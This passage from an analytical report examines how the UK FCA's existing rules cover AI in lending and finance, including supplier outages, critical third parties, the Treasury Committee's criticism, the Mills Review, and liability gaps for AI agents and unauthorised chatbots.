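About 1,500 borrowers contact the lender each day, and the assistant normally deals with 1,200 of them. If the supplier's model goes down, staff can help at most 500 people a day, taking the oldest cases first. They need three days to help everyone who made contact on the first day, which is just within the limit. If the model comes back on the fourth morning, the assistant can quickly clear the rest. If it stays down through the fourth day, about 1,000 people who made contact on the second day will still be waiting on the fifth, and the lender will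 have broken its own limit.

The lender should find this out from a test. It could then train more staff, or offer a simple web form for the most common requests. It could also pause arrears charges and demand letters during an outage, which costs little and prevents much of the harm to borrowers who can't get through. It should also check whether its staff's call-handling software uses the same model, because if it does, they will not manage 500 a day.

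The lender could also use a second model supplier. But the backup model would give different answers, so the lender would have to test it as carefully as the first and repeat the tests whenever either model changed. A backup not tested on bereaved or distressed borrowers might keep the service running but treat them badly. The two suppliers might also use the same cloud company. Financial Institutions News' *FCA reflects on operational resilience regime one year on* reports that the FCA, in its review of the first year of the full rules, said the 2025 disruptions at cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure had underlined the importance of resilience.

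The outage would not in itself make the chief operations officer liable, because the rules assume that disruption will happen. The FCA would have a much stronger case if the lender had never listed the model company among its suppliers, or if the officer had seen the test results and done nothing.

Impact tolerances work less well when a model keeps running but gets worse. After a bad update, the assistant might reply to every borrower within seconds but give a tenth of them wrong information. A monitor that checks only whether the service is up would miss the problem. The lender could set its own limit for wrong answers and treat a breach as a disruption, but the rules do not state this explicitly for AI.

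### AI that finds security flaws

AI can also threaten a firm's resilience from outside. In May 2026 the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury said the most advanced models could already exceed a skilled practitioner's cyber capabilities, and work faster and at lower cost. Their joint statement added no rules and, according to the law firm Freshfields, restated what the operational resilience rules and the SM&CR already require.

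The FCA then asked firms how they were preparing. On 2 September, according to A&O Shearman, it published what they had said. Firms' main difficulty was fixing flaws as fast as AI could find them. The FCA reported that even after experts had discarded many of the AI's findings, the genuine ones could strain the teams repairing them. Models could also combine several minor flaws into one serious route of attack, so firms could no longer safely rank flaws one at a time. Several firms called the technology a stress test of their existing defences.

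The lender may cause an outage if it installs every repair at once, but if it waits, an attacker may find a flaw before it is fixed. The FCA suggested that firms ask who is responsible for decisions about using AI in cyber defence, and whether key suppliers are ready for many more repairs. However, it said the publication created no new rules, guidance or expectations. The publication also relied on firms' own accounts, and the least prepared firms may have had little to report.

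### Critical third parties

Each lender can plan for the failure of its own supplier, but the plans may not work if many lenders need them at the same time. Suppose 60 lenders use the same model company and all name the same rival as their backup. Each plan might pass when tested alone, but if the first company failed, all 60 lenders would turn to the second at once, and it might not have the computing power to serve them. A bad update could also cause the same error at all 60, and no single lender would see that the error was widespread.

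The critical third parties regime deals with dependence of this kind. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, the Treasury can designate a supplier if its failure could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury considers how essential the supplier's services are and how many firms use them. Rules for designated suppliers took effect on 1 January 2025, covering areas including cyber security, system changes, testing and incident reporting. The FCA, the PRA and the Bank can demand information from a designated supplier, give it directions and, as a last resort, stop it from supplying financial firms.

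This would give the FCA some direct power it otherwise lacks over an AI company outside the regulatory perimeter. The rules on managing changes would particularly help the lender, because a regulator could ask how the company tests its weekly updates.

But according to Addleshaw Goddard, the Treasury had not designated any companies by spring 2026, despite pressure from the Treasury Committee. The regulators have no powers over a company under the regime until the Treasury designates it, however many firms depend on it.

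Cloud companies look like stronger candidates than AI developers, at least on the 2024 figures. The three most common suppliers made up 73% of the cloud providers that firms named, compared with 44% of the model providers. Firms described only 2% of their AI uses as fully autonomous, so in most cases a person could have stepped in if a model failed. The 44% and 2% figures may be out of date, because firms have since begun to use agents.

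A designated company could meet all the regime's requirements and still supply a model that treats some borrowers unfairly, because the regime is designed to keep services running and the financial system stable. Each lender would remain responsible for detecting that unfairness.

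## Whether the existing rules are enough

Critics of the FCA's position make two complaints. The first is that firms cannot tell what the FCA's broad rules require of an AI system. The FCA could address this by explaining its rules better. The second is that AI agents and general-purpose chatbots fit the rules badly or fall outside them. Fixing that may require a change in the law.

### The Treasury Committee's report

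The House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the Treasury and the financial regulators, published a report on AI in finance on 20 January 2026. More than three-quarters of UK financial firms were already using AI. The MPs worried about lending and insurance decisions that nobody could explain, the exclusion of disadvantaged customers, fraud, and misleading financial advice from chatbots. The Committee's chair, Meg Hillier, said she was not confident that the financial system was prepared for a major AI incident.

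The Committee accused the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury of a "wait-and-see" approach which, in Linklaters' summary, exposes consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. It made three recommendations:

- The FCA should publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how its consumer protection rules apply to AI, and on senior managers' accountability for harm that AI causes.
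- The FCA and the Bank should run stress tests based on AI scenarios.
- The Treasury should designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of 2026.

The law firm HFW notes that the Committee cannot impose legal obligations, so the regulators were free to refuse. HFW also reports a concern that confusion about the rules could slow the adoption of AI. If so, vague rules hinder the growth that the FCA cites as a reason not to write new rules, since a bank may shelve a tool if its lawyers can't tell whether it complies. But the FCA could remove only part of the uncertainty. In the 2024 survey by the Bank and the FCA, firms rated data protection law, which the FCA does not enforce, the highest regulatory constraint on AI.

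### The FCA's response

All three authorities rejected the "wait and see" label in responses the Committee published in April, according to *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (Wiles, 2026). The FCA repeated that its existing rules apply to AI and pointed to how much work it was doing on AI. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) lists a year of talks with industry, the 2024 *AI Update*, and the Supercharged Sandbox, which gives firms data and computing power for AI experiments.

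This is a fair answer to the criticism that the FCA is waiting, but it is less helpful to a firm that wants to know what the rules require. A lender in the sandbox can ask FCA staff about its own system, but its competitors don't hear the answers. The *AI Update* mostly matched existing rules to the government's principles and didn't specify how much testing a chatbot needs.

Five days after the Committee published the responses, Rusu promised the examples of good and poor practice. So the FCA rejected the criticism but went some way towards meeting the first recommendation.

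Firms welcomed the FCA's refusal to write AI rules but found it hard to apply the existing ones to new and untested uses, according to an article by the law firm Latham & Watkins on LawFuel. Some wanted worked examples, while others feared that examples would come to be treated as rules. That could happen without any change to the Handbook. If the FCA describes one lender's monthly bias test as good practice, a lender that tests every quarter has to be ready to explain why, and may decide that it is cheaper to test monthly too.

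Others saw little need for more rules of any kind. In the Chartered Insurance Institute's *PFS welcomes Treasury Select Committee's report on AI in financial services*, Matthew Connell of the Personal Finance Society, a professional body for financial advisers, argued that good governance could deal with the risks.

### Rules for particular technologies

The newspaper City AM published a more basic objection, that the FCA already regulates particular technologies and so can hardly refuse on principle to regulate AI. The best example is algorithmic trading, where firms must test their algorithms, limit the orders they can send, be able to cancel all outstanding orders at once, and review their systems each year.

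The rules on algorithmic trading came from EU law that the UK kept after Brexit, so they aren't evidence that the FCA would have chosen to write them. But they have applied since 2018 and are still useful despite changes in trading technology, probably because they focus on what a firm must be able to do, such as stop the system, rather than on how the algorithm reaches its decisions. They therefore apply to a machine-learning model as much as to a simple formula.

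The algorithmic trading precedent is weak support for a general AI rulebook, because AI does hundreds of jobs rather than one. It is better support for short, detailed rules about a single use with known dangers. For example, the FCA could require firms to let customers switch off any AI agent that can move their money.

### How far the October 2026 paper goes

The FCA published its practice paper more than two months before the Committee's deadline. FOW (2026) had reported in June that Alex Smith, the FCA's head of cross-cutting policy and strategy, wanted the paper to be based on the latest examples. The paper covers consumer protection and accountability, the two subjects on which the Committee wanted guidance, as well as operational resilience.

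The result is harder to call comprehensive. The Committee wanted to know who is responsible for harm caused by AI, and BCLP partner David Rundle still sees an accountability gap there, according to Investment Week. A set of examples is also bound to be incomplete, because it can include only what the FCA has come across.

The paper has a weaker legal status than the word "guidance" suggests. The Committee and Latham & Watkins both use that word, but the FCA published the paper as good and poor practice. When the FCA issued similar examples on consumer understanding in March, it said they were not meant to create new requirements, but that firms should use them to assess their own approach (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026). The October examples presumably have the same status.

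Firms may get some protection in return. The FCA has a policy of not punishing conduct in line with its guidance or other material it has published in support of the Handbook, and a firm that copied a published example of good practice could argue that the policy protects it. That argument would be less reliable for AI than for, say, a standard letter, because the same controls might work well on one firm's model and badly on another's.

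### Supervision and enforcement

Lawyers expect the FCA to get tougher. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that they warn the regulator has detected failings at more than 200 firms and is ready to act through supervision and enforcement. The number does not show how serious the failings are. Latham & Watkins also expects closer scrutiny, and advises firms to compare each use of AI with the examples and keep evidence of how they meet the FCA's expectations.

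Firms have good reason to take the examples seriously even though they are not binding. A firm accused of causing foreseeable harm under the Consumer Duty will struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen a problem the FCA had already described in public. The FCA also plans to use AI in its own supervision, which should help it find such firms sooner. However, Rathi has assured firms that the FCA will not pursue them every time something goes wrong.

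No FCA enforcement case so far seems to have centred on a firm's use of AI. The nearest may be the £27.8 million fine that the FCA imposed on Citigroup's London trading business in 2024. A trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares mistakenly created an order worth $444 billion. The firm's controls blocked part of it, but the rest reached a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. The FCA relied on both its broad Principles and its algorithmic trading rules. So the Principles can support a large fine over an automated system, but the original mistake was human, and the case doesn't show how the FCA would judge a model that made a bad decision by itself.

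### The Mills Review

The FCA used the Mills Review to examine how AI, including AI agents, could change retail finance by 2030 and beyond. Its board asked Sheldon Mills, the executive responsible for the Consumer Duty, to lead the work. The FCA's *Review into the long-term impact of AI on retail financial services* (2026) opened the review on 27 January and gave respondents four weeks to submit evidence on the technology, markets and firms, consumers, and regulation. Mills's team of economists, technologists, supervisors and other specialists also drew on academic research and developments abroad.

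The FCA published Mills's findings on 6 July. According to Freshfields, Mills found that the current framework was a strong foundation for finance that uses AI, and recommended neither AI-specific regulation nor wholesale reform. Freshfields adds that he qualified this conclusion for several regimes, including operational resilience and the regulatory perimeter.

The finding deserves less weight than one from an outside inquiry. Mills had helped to run the framework he was reviewing, and he had already said in his opening paper that "the task is not to rewrite these frameworks" and that it would be premature to recommend major changes to regulation or law. He was therefore unlikely to conclude that the FCA needed an AI rulebook.

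But he asked whether AI systems could offer something equivalent to regulated advice while staying outside the regulatory perimeter. He expected consumers to move in stages from asking AI to explain things, to taking its recommendations, to letting it act for them. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) takes his main message to be that AI is changing from a back-office tool into a more autonomous part of how firms deliver regulated services.

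Mills made seven recommendations about how the FCA should adapt. The most important one for agents and chatbots is that the FCA should review the perimeter within three to six months, according to A&O Shearman. The six-month limit falls in early January 2027. The FCA does not seem to have announced an outcome yet.

### Where agents strain the rules

The Bank of England has been more doubtful than the FCA and suggested that AI agents may need new rules or safeguards. The law firm Burges Salmon quotes a speech on agents that shop and agents that trade: "Our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". The speaker's main worries about shopping agents were how users give secure consent, especially to many transactions at once, and who is liable when an agent makes a mistake or is deceived by a fraudster. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to financial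 stability, has asked the Bank and the FCA to do more work on agents in payments and financial markets.

Suppose a woman lets an AI agent pay her household bills, up to £200 each. A fraudster emails a fake electricity bill for £180, and the agent pays it. Her bank would normally have to refund a payment she had not authorised, and separate reimbursement rules would usually cover one she had been tricked into making. But she gave the agent general permission and never saw the bill, and the fraudster tricked the agent. She and her bank could each reasonably argue that the other should bear the loss, because the rules assume that a person decides to make each payment.

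The FCA addressed agents directly on 24 November 2026 in *Our approach to Agentic AI*. The fullest account is Albu's (2026) *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*. A regulated firm and its senior managers stay responsible for an AI agent whether the firm builds or buys it. They must be able to show that they understand how much autonomy the agent has, what risks it creates, and what controls it needs, both in real time and under stress.

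The FCA also expects firms to prepare for customers' own agents by working out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has allowed it to do, and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. It asked firms to consider whether to accept payments ordered by an agent at all, and what liabilities they would take on if they did. These are the right questions, but each firm will have to answer them for itself, and two banks could easily give the woman with the fake bill different answers.

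The FCA separately advised consumers on ways to keep control, such as approving each transaction or setting limits in advance, according to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026). O'Hanlon's *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (2026) reported that by 30 November the regulator was also outlining good and poor practice for agents. The FCA plans an "Agentic Policy Sprint", at which firms, technology companies and policymakers will work on these problems together, but it has not set a date.

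### A chatbot that starts arranging loans

In its November statement, the FCA warned technology companies more bluntly that they may need authorisation even if they describe themselves as technology providers, because Parliament decides where the boundary of regulation lies. Stan (2026) explains in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* that a company has to work out which activities need approval once its agent goes from giving information to moving money, arranging borrowing or making investment decisions.

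Suppose a technology company with no FCA authorisation runs a general-purpose chatbot, and a user asks it how to borrow £5,000 over three years. The chatbot explains how personal loans work and compares some published rates. This is usually outside the FCA's perimeter. Now suppose it misreads her situation and tells her that a loan at 20% a year is her best option, when she could have had one at 10%. She applies on the lender's website. The lender describes the loan clearly and checks that she can afford it, as the rules require, and she takes it out.

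She will pay about £770 more than she needed to, and quite possibly nobody has broken an FCA rule. The lender treated her properly. The chatbot caused the loss, but the Consumer Duty does not apply to the company behind it, no senior manager there answers to the FCA, and she can't take the company to the Financial Ombudsman Service. General consumer law applies, and the Competition and Markets Authority can fine businesses that mislead consumers, but an unintentional chatbot error may not be enough. The FCA has welcomed the government's plan to bring chatbots under the Online Safety Act, but the Act mainly concerns illegal content and harm to children, so it is unlikely to help her.

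The company then adds a feature that lets the chatbot fill in the application and send it to the lender. Introducing borrowers to lenders as a business is credit broking, which needs authorisation, so comparison websites that pass customers on to lenders are generally authorised. If the company gets authorised, the Consumer Duty applies to its broking. It could not, for instance, steer the borrower towards the 20% loan to earn more commission. The borrower could also complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service.

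If the company carries on without authorisation, it commits a criminal offence, and the FCA says it will use its powers to intervene where necessary. The lender also has a reason to check that the company is authorised, because it may be unable to enforce a loan that came through an unauthorised broker. But the Duty still would not bind the company, because the FCA's rules on how to treat customers apply only to firms it has authorised.

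It is not always clear whether a chatbot is giving regulated advice. The FCA acknowledged that the legal questions can be complex, especially where a language model relies on personalised context. For example, a chatbot might describe index funds in general terms to one user, and tell another, whose age, salary and savings it has stored, to put £10,000 into a particular fund. The second answer looks much more like regulated advice, though the company has not changed the product. The FCA expects to keep assessing such services as they change, but it can't see every conversation.

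The FCA's perimeter review could lead to clearer guidance on which services it regulates today, and the FCA can publish that guidance itself. Extending regulation to a chatbot that only compares loans would need legislation, which could take as long as it did for buy-now-pay-later credit.
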